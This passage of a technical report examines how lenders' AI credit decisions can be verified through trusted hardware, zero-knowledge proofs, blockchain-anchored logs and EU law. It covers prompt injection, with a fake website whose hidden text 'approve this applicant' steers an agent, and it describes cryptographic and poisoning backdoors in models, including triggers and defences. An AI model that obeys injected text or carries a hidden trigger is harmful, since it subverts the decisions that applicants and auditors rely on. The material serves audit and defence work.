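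Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. That separation largely disappears if the lender owns the machine, because the lender then has a motive to forge a score and physical access to the hardware. The attestation would still reveal an honest mistake, such as a server running a newer model than the committed one. It would also hinder an employee who can log in but can't open the server. It would add little to the lender's own word if the lender were determined to cheat.

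If a cloud company owns the machine, the lender needs an accomplice inside a guarded data centre to tamper with it. The company would gain little from helping the lender refuse one loan, and it would risk its reputation. The applicant's letter should include the company's signed statement that the machine is in its data centre, because otherwise the lender could secretly move the software to its own server. A government could also order the cloud company to cooperate. In 2023, US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. For the lender, such orders threaten the secrecy of its applicants' data more than the correctness of their scores.

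A regulator could control which software keys the contract accepts, even though it can't hold the chip's own key. It would inspect the code and the weights, check the attestation, and certify the public key from step 2. The contract would pay only on scores signed with a certified key, so the lender couldn't switch models without approval. However, if the server stayed in the lender's building, the lender could still try to steal the certified key after the inspection. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep the machine or require a cloud company to keep it. The regulator would also have to certify a new key after every update, so a slow regulator could delay an urgent repair.

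### How a breach would look afterwards

A cryptographic proof doesn't require any of these parties to be honest. The applicant relies on mathematical assumptions, the software that checks the proof, and the secret setup if the system uses one. She doesn't need to know whose computer produced the proof.

Someone who steals the signing key of a trusted execution environment (TEE) can forge scores with valid signatures that look exactly like real ones. The chip's maker can revoke its certificate after learning of the theft, but that doesn't show which earlier scores were forged. Recording scores on a blockchain helps a little, because a score recorded before the theft can't have been forged with the stolen key. But the date of the theft may never be known.

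A faulty proof system can also accept false statements without leaving a trace. The fault would be in the method or its software, which outsiders can inspect if the developers publish them. After a repair, the lender could prove its old decisions again, because the integer model always gives the same score for the same input. The lender would have to explain any score it could no longer prove. With an ordinary floating-point model in a TEE, an auditor who re-ran old decisions would have to allow for rounding differences and could miss a forged result in a close case.

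A broken TEE can also expose the model and the applicants' data, and no later correction can make them secret again. Using several TEEs makes it harder to forge a score unnoticed but makes leaks more likely. Suppose three companies each run the model in a TEE, and each TEE has an independent 1% chance of being breached. An attacker must breach all three to forge a score unnoticed, and the chance of that is 0.01³, or one in a million. Stealing the data takes only one breach, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

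The lender could combine the two methods by running the integer version of its model in a cloud company's TEE and producing a proof only when an applicant disputes her score. Most decisions would then require trust in the chip maker and the cloud company, but a disputed decision could be checked without trusting either, provided the lender had kept the weights and the input.

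## What stays unproved when the computation is proved correct

Suppose the lender has used a cryptographic proof, a second run or a trusted execution environment to settle claim 3, that the committed model gave this output on this input. The refused applicant can be sure that the model matching a certain hash turned a certain file into a score of 580. But the lender chose the model and prepared the file, and may have had several valid scores to pick from.

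### The approved model and the whole prompt

A commitment fixes a model's weights but doesn't show where they came from. Suppose a regulator rejects version 1 of the lender's model and approves version 2. The lender commits to version 1 anyway and proves every decision with it. All the proofs are valid, but the applicant sees only a hash on the blockchain and can't tell which version it belongs to.

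Anchuri and colleagues point out that both sides of any such protocol have to agree on which function the prover is computing. In Sable, the proof system for language models, they do this through a registry. Solberg has the registry publish a commitment to each model's weights and a hash of everything else that affects the result, such as the lookup tables and rounding steps. A lender that supplied its own tables could keep the approved weights and still get different scores, so Solberg doesn't allow the operator to supply either value.

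For an open model, anyone can download the weights and recompute both values without trusting the registry. Most lenders keep their credit models secret, so someone has to inspect the weights in confidence and vouch for the commitment. The regulator is probably the best candidate. It could store the approved values in the smart contract, which would reject proofs for any other model. The inspection should also confirm that every weight lies between −127 and 127, because Sable's security proof assumes this. Solberg suggests that the developer of a secret model could prove this bound once per release.

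If the lender uses a language model, the input includes the lender's own instructions. The lender could put "Refuse anyone who changed jobs this year" in front of every application. The proof would then cover both the instructions and the application, and an applicant who received only a hash of the input wouldn't notice the added instruction. Sable's verifier therefore needs the full text. The applicant converts it into tokens herself. If the lender has added a sentence that isn't in her text, her tokens don't match the ones in the proof and the check fails.

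The lender may consider its prompt a trade secret. Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the prompt hidden but commits to it together with the weights, so the lender can't switch to a harsher prompt for one applicant. The lender could still use a harsh prompt for everyone, so someone else has to read it before the commitment goes into the registry.

### Several valid results to choose from

A language model that picks its words at random can approve an application in one run and refuse it in the next. Suppose it refuses a certain applicant in 20% of runs. A lender that wants to refuse her needs five runs on average to get a refusal, and has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one in ten runs. Because every run was computed correctly, the lender can choose any of them and prove it.

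Sable prevents this by computing the seed partly from the applicant's own random number, called a nonce, so the lender gets only one valid result per nonce. However, the lender can still report a technical error whenever the model approves and ask the applicant to apply again. The new application comes with a new nonce, which gives the lender another draw.

Solberg suggests that clients count such refusals, or send a nonce only after the operator has committed to answering. In the lender's case, the signed receipt for an application could include the nonce. The contract would accept one nonce per application number and seize part of the lender's bond if no result arrived within two days. Song's design also uses client nonces, mainly to stop a provider from returning an old answer to a new request. But it lets the provider contribute a nonce too, and Song says the system doesn't protect against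 a provider trying out many of them, so a lender shouldn't contribute any randomness.

Turning off the random choices would be simpler, since the model would then always pick the most likely token and give the same answer on every run. But the lender could still vary the input, for example by listing the debts before the income or writing "2400.00" instead of "2,400". In a close case, one of these versions may lead to a refusal. Asking the lender to commit to the input in advance wouldn't help, because it could try all the versions privately first. The registry would also have to fix the template, down to the order of the documents and the number format. FlashProve-Next has such a rule, which gives every request exactly one valid encoding.

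The lender could also cut an answer short. Suppose the model writes, "Refuse the loan of 10,000 euros, but offer 6,000." If the lender drops everything after the comma, the applicant gets a plain refusal. Under Sable's stopping rule, an answer must end with a special stop token or reach a maximum length that is part of the proved statement. The rule prevents this kind of cut only if somebody checks the maximum, since a lender could set it to ten tokens and cut off the offer while still following the rule.

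An honest lender sometimes can't produce a proof, because Sable's integer function has no defined result if an intermediate value grows too large, and the prover then has to stop. A dishonest lender could falsely claim this happened to avoid providing a proof. With an open model, the applicant can run the function and see whether it fails. Such failures should be very rare, since Solberg found none for any of three models in a scan of 296,960 tokens of Wikipedia text. A lender that reports them every day is probably hiding something.

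### The integer model and the original

Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the floating-point original and also tested two common ways of compressing the model to 8 bits. MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of 1,319 school maths problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model does as well as if it were guessing among five equally likely tokens each time.

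| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Perplexity | Same most likely token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit floating point | 5.151 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.186 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 5.231 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer function | 5.580 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's version has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, and its most likely token differs from the original's at almost one position in seven. The exam scores fall much less, by 1.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K, presumably because many different wordings lead to the same answer.

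But a small change in the average score can hide a larger number of changed answers. On GSM8K, the integer version of another model, Qwen3-32B, scored 1.7 points below the original. The original alone solved 54 problems, and the integer version alone solved 31. So 85 problems, or 6.4%, were solved by only one of the two versions, although their totals differ by only 23. A lender that looked only at average accuracy would miss most of the applicants whose outcome depends on the version.

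If the lender makes all its decisions with the integer version, each proof is about the decision it actually made. The lender then has to show the regulator that this version is good enough, and can't rely on tests of the original. The difference between the versions becomes dangerous if the lender decides with the original and keeps the integer version for disputes. Suppose the original gives an applicant 655, and the lender refuses her by mistake. When she complains, the lender runs the integer version, gets 645 and produces a valid proof of that score. The lender can then use the proof to defend the refusal, even though the original's score was high enough for approval.

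The gap in perplexity shrank by 37% when Solberg increased the precision from 8 bits to 12 for the values that the model compares to set how much weight each earlier word gets. Sable can't yet prove that version, and Solberg estimates that proving it would take about 30% longer for 4,096 tokens.

Song avoids the problem by proving random samples of the original floating-point run, but this requires a tolerance. With the default settings, FlashProve-Next may accept an answer even if the provider has replaced just under half of its tokens. Those settings suit a customer who worries about getting a cheaper model, which would affect nearly everything, but not the applicant, since the lender only has to change "approve" to "refuse". Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much computation for proving, and one changed word in a long answer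 would still fall below the threshold.

### False inputs, and agents that collect their own

A forged payslip can lead to a valid proof of a wrong decision, because the proof doesn't check the applicant's income. The best remedy is to get the figure from the bank or the tax office with evidence of its source, and to keep the input so that someone can correct it later. A valid proof still makes errors easier to find. If an applicant complains about her score, investigators can rule out a calculation error and concentrate on the data and the model.

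An AI agent has this problem many times over. Suppose the lender's agent asks a credit bureau about the applicant's debts, looks up her employer's website and consults a fraud-detection service before it decides. The model runs once per step, and each run takes in everything that came before:

y₃ = F(W, x ‖ y₁ ‖ o₁ ‖ y₂ ‖ o₂, r)

Here x is the application, y₁ and y₂ are the agent's first two actions, and o₁ and o₂ are the results it got back. A proof of this step shows that the model chose action y₃ from these inputs. But o₁ and o₂ came from outside the computation, and the proof doesn't show that they are right. If an agent collects 20 results and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

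Some of these results may also be written to manipulate the model. If the employer's website is a fake containing the hidden text "approve this applicant", and the model obeys, the proof still shows that the model computed its response to the page correctly. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the system's goals. Answers from other AI models, such as a classifier that screens the documents, need their own commitments and proofs.

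The agent can collect a signed receipt or other evidence of the source for each result, as it could for a single input. A verifier should also check that the context of each run contains the previous actions and results unchanged. Otherwise, the lender could show the model only the convenient results. Even with this check, the lender could let the agent query the bureau several times and start the official run with the answer it prefers, unless the bureau keeps its own record of the queries.

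### Biased and backdoored models

A biased model gives biased results even when the lender runs it correctly. If the model marks people down for living in certain postcodes, a proof for every decision shows only that the lender ran the same model each time. This stops the lender from showing the auditor a fair model and using a biased one on customers, as long as the proofs for the audit and for customers' decisions refer to the same commitment. The auditor still has to test the model to find the bias.

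Testing may not be enough if someone has hidden a fault in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. The company then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to alter their applications slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves their loans.

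Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with honest training. Let h be a model that the agreed training method produces, with outputs +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". The dishonest company instead produces a model h̃ and a secret key. For an input x, the key gives a second input x′ that is very close to x, with

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the inspector may see:

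- The inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which nearly all cryptography assumes), an undetectable backdoor exists for every training method. Seeing altered inputs that work doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.
- The inspector also gets the complete weights and training data. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard to solve, an undetectable backdoor still exists for models trained with Random Fourier Features. This method trains only the last layer of a network with a single hidden layer. For inputs of d numbers and any ε > 0, the key changes roughly d^ε of them. With d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, that is about ten.

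The second result is more alarming, but its conditions exclude the deep networks that companies mostly use. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and have a similar result for another single-hidden-layer network under a different assumption. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* to have extended it to pre-trained deep image classifiers. In the first result, someone who reads the weights may notice something odd but still can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

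Suppose the lender's model has such a backdoor, and a customer of the profile-cleaning service asks for 5,003 euros instead of 5,000. The model gives her a high score, and the lender can prove that the committed model produced that score from her input. If the lender didn't know about the backdoor when it committed to the model, the commitment also keeps the backdoor in place.

Proving that the training was correct isn't enough in the second result, because the company runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Such a proof helps only if the random numbers come from the bank, or from several parties, at least one of them honest. It also requires the bank to specify the method, so it doesn't help a bank that hired the company for its expertise.

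An attacker can also plant a backdoor through false labels in the training data, which is easier than tampering with the training itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that these backdoors can't reach the same strength. To install one, the training software has to learn from labelled examples which inputs should trigger it. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same software and learn the same rule. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The defender still has to obtain the examples, perhaps after an attack, and the argument doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimised against a secret key.

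Some remedies don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers, which cancels changes much smaller than the noise. The lender could do something similar by rounding loan amounts to the nearest 100 euros. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Further training doesn't reliably help, because a dishonest company can build the network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows how to remove all backdoors from a model without detecting them, but only if the correct answers roughly follow a certain kind of mathematical pattern. To rely on this method, a lender would have to know that loan repayment follows such a pattern.

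For many lenders, a simpler model is the best protection against secret rules. An auditor can read all twenty weights of a scorecard, and the score is just the sum of twenty products, so it can't contain a rule the auditor doesn't see.

### Errors in the proof system

A valid proof shows that the calculation was correct only if the mathematics of the proof system and the software that implements it are sound, and researchers have found faults in both.

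Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method, which uses hashes in place of the verifier's random numbers, usually treat the hash function's outputs as truly random. Solberg's error estimate for Sable does the same. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that become insecure with a real hash function, but those had all been designed to fail. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard type of proof system, based on a method called GKR, can also fail. For any real hash function, they could construct a program for which the system accepts a proof of a false result. They could also rewrite an existing program so that it did the same job but allowed a false proof.

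The attacker must control the program, so the attack is hard to use against a published system that everyone runs in the same form. Sable also uses GKR, but its equations are public and the lender doesn't write them. A lender that designed its own proof program for its own model could cheat much more easily. The registry should therefore record which proof program goes with each model, and someone independent should have written or reviewed that program.

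Programming errors are a more ordinary danger. The equations have to rule out every wrong value, and developers sometimes leave out an equation they need. For example, a proof that 12,000 / 128 rounds down to 93 has to include a check that the remainder is less than 128. Without that check, the prover could claim that the result is 0 and the remainder 12,000, because 12,000 = 128 × 0 + 12,000. A dishonest lender could use this to erase a large value in the middle of the calculation. Ordinary tests can miss such an error because honest proofs still pass.

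Developers can reduce the risk by having a computer check the security argument. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve comes with machine-checked proofs that its protocol is secure, but its developers have only tested the programs that implement the protocol, not proved them correct. Song has written the FlashProve-Next verifier in two programming languages. Comparing the versions can reveal a coding error in either one, but not a mistake in the design they share.

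If a contract pays as soon as a proof passes, the lender loses money when a faulty verifier accepts an invalid proof. The lender can limit the loss with a daily cap on payouts and a short delay for large ones. Somebody also needs the power to replace a faulty verifier, and that person could use it to replace a working one.

### Proofs of training, test scores and fairness

Developers have started to prove more than single decisions, hoping to show that a model was trained properly, performs well or treats people fairly.

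A full proof of training covers every step in which the software runs the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove each step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only a few training steps in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer commits to the data, the design and the starting weights, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. An auditor picks steps at random, and the developer proves that those steps followed the plan. Because a developer could invent consistent records of a run that never happened, devices the auditor controls also record the traffic between the machines. For a model with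 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead for the developer of about 2 to 10%, not counting the proofs themselves. They have not yet measured the complete system, and they think a working version would take about 36 months.

Even a perfect proof of training would not show whether the labels were sound. If the lender trains its model on past decisions, and its loan officers used to turn down people from certain districts, the model learns to do the same. The proof would still pass, because the lender did train the model on the data it had committed to.

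Despite its name, which stands for a proof of training, zkLLMPoT proves a test result. The auditor first chooses a measure of error L and a range of acceptable values. The lender commits to the weights θ. Only then does the auditor reveal the test cases S, so the lender can't tune the model to them. The lender runs the model f on these cases and proves that

v = L(f(θ, S))

For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated each total by adding up the times for separate operations, which they tested on artificial data. At 50 seconds each, proving the results for 1,000 past loan applications would take one GPU about 14 hours.

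The auditor also needs to know the right answers. It can look up which past borrowers repaid, but nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. The test therefore leaves out refused applicants, including the one who complained. A model could pass easily and still refuse thousands of people who would have repaid.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a 2024 framework by South and colleagues that also proves test results and accepts any model in the common ONNX file format. The largest model they list for its underlying toolkit has 250,000 parameters. Such a proof shows that the committed model got the stated score on the stated test, but if the lender picks the test cases, it can pick easy ones.

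ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, lets outsiders ask questions about a model and its training data while both stay secret. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor could then ask a lender how many loans in its training data went to each district, and the lender would publish the answer with a proof. The proof of training is again the slow part. Liang and colleagues cite 328 seconds per step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters. The answers are correct for the committed data, whether or not that data is accurate.

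Auditors could also use zkLLMPoT to check fairness by measuring the difference between the model's errors for two groups of people. But they need to know who belongs to which group, and a lender may have no record of its applicants' ethnic origin.

FairProof (2024), by Yadav and colleagues, works on individual decisions instead. For each applicant, it proves that the model would have given the same answer if her sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnic origin, had been different and her other details had changed by up to a stated amount. A larger amount makes the guarantee stronger. FairProof needs no labels, and the lender can keep its model secret.

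But somebody has to decide which attributes count as sensitive. The lender's model never receives an applicant's ethnic origin, so changing that has no effect on the score, but it does receive her postcode. If the postcode counts as ordinary, the certificate covers only small changes to it, and the model can pass while giving lower scores to whole districts. If the postcode counts as sensitive, the same model fails for every applicant whose result depends on where she lives.

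## What the law requires of AI records, and what a blockchain adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. From December 2027, it will require automatic logs for such systems, so lenders in the EU will have to log their models' decisions. The Act's logging rules don't mention blockchains, and an ordinary log can satisfy them.

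### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The logging duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new start dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* are 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

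The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use. The Act prescribes particular entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a lender has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

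Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider of a system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The lender built its model and uses it, so it has both duties. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

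Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right may start sooner than the logging duties because it is in a different chapter of the Act. A lender could argue that it should start with the other rules for high-risk systems, since it covers only those systems.

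| Duty | Tamper-evidence | Completeness | Truth | Would an ordinary log do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12: automatic logging | Not mentioned | The system must be able to log relevant events, but nobody has to prove that none is missing | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Articles 19 and 26(6): keeping logs | Not mentioned | The company must not delete logs too early | Not mentioned | Yes, with backups |
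| Article 86: explanation | Not mentioned | The explanation must cover the main elements | The explanation should match the actual decision | Only as raw material |

Article 12 arguably implies some protection against tampering, because a log the lender can secretly rewrite doesn't make anything traceable. That reading is reasonable for a company with a motive to rewrite its log. The lender could still choose the method, and storage that nobody can overwrite, or a log that the regulator countersigns, would work as well as a blockchain.

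Showing that the records are complete is harder. If the lender's software can't log certain refusals, the lender has probably breached Article 12, but the root it anchors that evening is still valid.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs are insufficient when people and AI systems share high-risk work. These logs usually record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who does what and who checks it. Suppose an employee has to confirm each of a model's refusals. The log shows that he clicked "confirm" at 4 p.m., but not whether he had opened the file or knew he could overrule the model. The paper's reading of Article 12 goes beyond the text, but the gap it identifies is real. Anchoring the log on a blockchain can't fill that gap, because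 the missing information was never recorded.

A cryptographic proof doesn't satisfy Article 86 either. It can show that the committed model gave the applicant 580, but not why. With the twenty-weight scorecard, the lender can list how many points each fact added or took away. With a language model, the lender might send her the model's written reasons. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all show customers at least some of their models' reasoning, but warns that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A proof of inference could therefore confirm that the model wrote "refused because of high debts" without showing that her debts caused the refusal. The lender could test that by lowering the debts in her file and running the model again.

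### Ledger records in court

Suppose the applicant sues, and the lender shows the court her log entry with a matching root. The court first has to decide whether the entry is genuine, and some laws make that easier for blockchain records.

In the EU, Regulation 2024/1183 added electronic ledgers to the eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services. A court can't reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or lacks official approval. For a "qualified" ledger, the court also presumes that the records are in chronological order and unaltered. But a ledger qualifies only if approved companies under government supervision run it. Anyone who puts up the deposit can help run Ethereum, so the lender's anchors there would get no presumption, and the judge would weigh them like other evidence.

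Vermont has had a statute on blockchain evidence, the General Assembly's *Blockchain enabling*, since 2016. Under it, a blockchain record needs no further proof of authenticity if a qualified person declares under oath when the record entered the blockchain, when it was retrieved, and that keeping such records was a regular practice. Courts also presume that the record was added at the time shown on the blockchain, by the person the blockchain identifies. In the lender's case, the presumed time would be 11 p.m., when it anchored the log, even if the log entry is marked 9 a.m.

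However, the presumption does not extend to the "truthfulness, validity, or legal status of the contents". Someone who disputes a record's authenticity has to produce evidence, but the presumption doesn't shift the burden of persuading the court about the record's accuracy. This limit in Vermont's law is in effect the oracle problem, since a court can presume who recorded the applicant's debts and when, but not that she owed the money.

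Under the statute, the court treats the lender's entry, when accompanied by the sworn declaration, as an ordinary business record. This exempts it from the general ban on hearsay unless its source or preparation looks untrustworthy. The court can then consider the debt figure, though it doesn't have to believe it. Conventional business records can qualify for the same exemption.

The lender might also have to argue about what counts as a blockchain record. The definition requires a decentralised ledger, so a hash chain that only the lender holds wouldn't qualify. With anchoring, only the 32-byte value is on the blockchain, while the entry is on the lender's server. The lender would have to persuade the court that the 20 hashes connecting them amount to "a valid application of blockchain technology". That seems a fair reading, but the lender would probably need an expert witness to explain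 the tree.

Neither law creates a presumption that every decision was recorded on the ledger. If the applicant claims that sixty similar refusals are missing, the lender must use other evidence to answer her.

### Erasing data from a permanent record

A record that nobody can alter is useful in court but causes problems under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it, but in practice nobody can erase an entry on Ethereum.

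In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, finalised *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The board generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain and adds that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the law. It also considers a hash of personal data to be personal data.

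This may seem odd, since nobody can run a hash function backwards. But people can guess. Suppose someone knows everything in the applicant's record except her income, debts and score. If there are 100 plausible incomes, 500 plausible debt figures and 551 possible scores, that makes

100 × 500 × 551 ≈ 28 million

combinations. A computer that hashes a million of them per second would find the right one in less than half a minute.

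The random number that practical commitments mix in, called a salt, prevents this:

leaf = H( salt ‖ record )

With a 128-bit salt, a guesser would also have to try up to 2^128 possible salts, which is infeasible. Salts are needed even though only the root goes on-chain, because every Merkle proof contains the hash of a neighbouring record. Without them, an applicant who received her own proof could use that hash to check guesses about the finances of the next person in the log.

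When the lender must erase a record, it deletes the record and its salt but keeps the leaf, so everyone else's proofs still work. According to the EDPB, the hash should then no longer be linkable to the original data, provided the hash function remains secure and nobody has leaked the salt.

The board also describes a stronger option, a commitment that hides the data perfectly. A standard example is

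C = g^m · h^r

where m is the record written as a number, r is a secret random number, and g and h are fixed public elements of a suitable mathematical group. For every possible record there is an r that gives the same C. Once the lender has deleted m and r, C fits an approval just as well as a refusal, and no amount of computing power can change that.

However, such a commitment binds the lender less firmly. Anyone who could calculate the number x for which h = g^x could pass off a different record m′ as the original by using r′ = r + (m − m′)/x. Today's computers can't calculate x for a well-chosen group, but a large quantum computer could. No commitment can be both perfectly binding and perfectly private, so the lender would accept a long-term risk to claim 1, that the record is unaltered, in return for lasting privacy.

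Neither method is guaranteed to be legal. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The test for anonymous data may also change. PPC Land (2026) reports that the board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, open for comment until 30 October 2026, add a criterion about identifying people by inference.

Deletion also makes later checks impossible. The applicant can no longer show what the lender recorded about her, and an auditor can't re-run the model on her data. The lender's cheapest plan is to produce a proof of inference only when somebody complains, but this works only while it still has the input. A dishonest lender could delete an embarrassing record and claim that its retention period had expired.

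An auditor can partly guard against this by counting the missing records. If the lender can't produce the records for 400 leaves, it should have a list of 400 deletions with dates and reasons. The count stops being useful once the retention period ends and the lender deletes everything. The lender could also give the applicant a copy of her record with its salt and proof, so she could still check it after the lender deleted its own. But her copy would keep the hash linkable to her, at least for anyone she shows it to.

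Exceptions to the right to erasure make this conflict less severe in practice. A lender can keep records that another law requires or that it needs for legal claims. It could keep the salts until the deadline for lawsuits has passed, if it can justify keeping them that long.

Corrections are easier. If the credit bureau overstated the applicant's debts, the lender can sometimes meet its duty to correct the error by adding an entry that cancels the old one, although the old one remains visible. If the law requires the lender to erase the wrong figure, it has to delete the record and salt as before.

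The GDPR also affects the contract that pays the loans. The EDPB says that running a smart contract can itself be an automated decision. Where the GDPR's rules on such decisions apply, a person must be able to contest the outcome and get a human to intervene, whatever the blockchain records. Suppose the contract pays only with proof of a score of at least 650. If the applicant scores lower but an employee reviews her case and approves the loan, the contract still won't pay. The lender therefore needs another way to pay, such as a transaction signed by two employees and logged as an override. This would let the lender comply with the law, but it would also let employees pay out loans that the model had refused.

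The board wants companies to use a public blockchain only if at least one of their purposes requires public access. Otherwise, it prefers blockchains with an authority that decides who may take part, because they make it clearer who is responsible for the data. The lender would struggle to show that its log requires public access, since a regulator could countersign the roots without publishing anything.

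### How ready the tools are for regulators

A regulator could demand more than a log, such as an attestation or a proof with each decision. To examine how realistic such demands would be, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use. Six monitor what a model does, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict it. Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, choosing the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The agreement is reasonable, but the sample is small.

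Ansari rated 15 methods "currently deployable", including usage metering, access control and rate limits. That rating means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, not that the method would withstand someone determined to cheat. Proofs of inference got the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D", which means that key components are missing and may take five to ten years to develop. None of the four providers offered such proofs, and Ansari judged them orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use with the largest models.

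The first reason still applies to a lender that wants to buy proofs from a large provider. The second looks too pessimistic given the newest systems. Sable's overhead is close to 100-fold, but 6.4 cents per proof is affordable for a disputed loan or a daily sample. Ansari's "near-term" category, for technology that exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up, seems a better fit for open models with about 32 billion parameters. The more cautious rating is easier to defend for secret models whose proofs a contract has to check, since Sable doesn't yet hide the weights or produce proofs small enough for Ethereum.

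Ansari also asked which methods would work against different adversaries. Against a deployer with medium resources, Ansari rated only two as adequate: attestation by trusted hardware and signatures on AI agents' tool calls. The rating for attestation seems too high if the deployer owns the server, because researchers forged attestations with inexpensive equipment in 2025.

Ansari rated 17 of the 20 methods inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The other three, attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits, offered only partial protection. A state can run models in its own data centres, where commercial providers can't meter or filter their use.

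Proofs of inference were among the 17 because no provider offers them yet. Ansari gave attestation credit for products that companies could soon build but didn't do the same for proofs. Under the same standard, proofs might have been rated partial, since even a state couldn't practically forge one if the proof system is sound. They would still not be adequate, because a state could prove every run of an approved model and secretly run another model without proofs. This is the problem of the sixty missing refusals on a much larger scale. To notice the hidden runs, an inspector would need other evidence, such as the number of chips or their power use.

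### What auditors still have to do

Software can recompute the lender's roots and check its proofs, which leaves auditors more time for work that needs people. Legislators can require audits, as in Illinois's 2026 audit law, SB 315, but how much an audit reveals depends largely on what the auditor examines.

To find applicants missing from the log, an auditor can take names from the credit bureau's list of queries or the lender's incoming mail and look for them there. For some of these applicants, she should also compare the income and debts in the log with documents from the employer or the bank. If each file takes 20 minutes, 300 files take 100 hours, so she can't check files every day the way software can check proofs.

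She should also choose the model's tests herself. Ansari points out that evaluation reports from AI providers' tools are neither independent nor tamper-evident. If her tests show that the model marks people down for where they live, she has to find out whether the lender has a legitimate reason, and a court may have to decide whether that reason is good enough.

Finally, the auditor has to check whether human review is more than a formality. If an employee confirms 2,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, he spends an average of 14.4 seconds on each. The auditor can get the times from the log, and if the lender anchored it promptly, the employee can't have changed them later to make the reviews look slower. She still has to sit beside him to see what he reads before he clicks.
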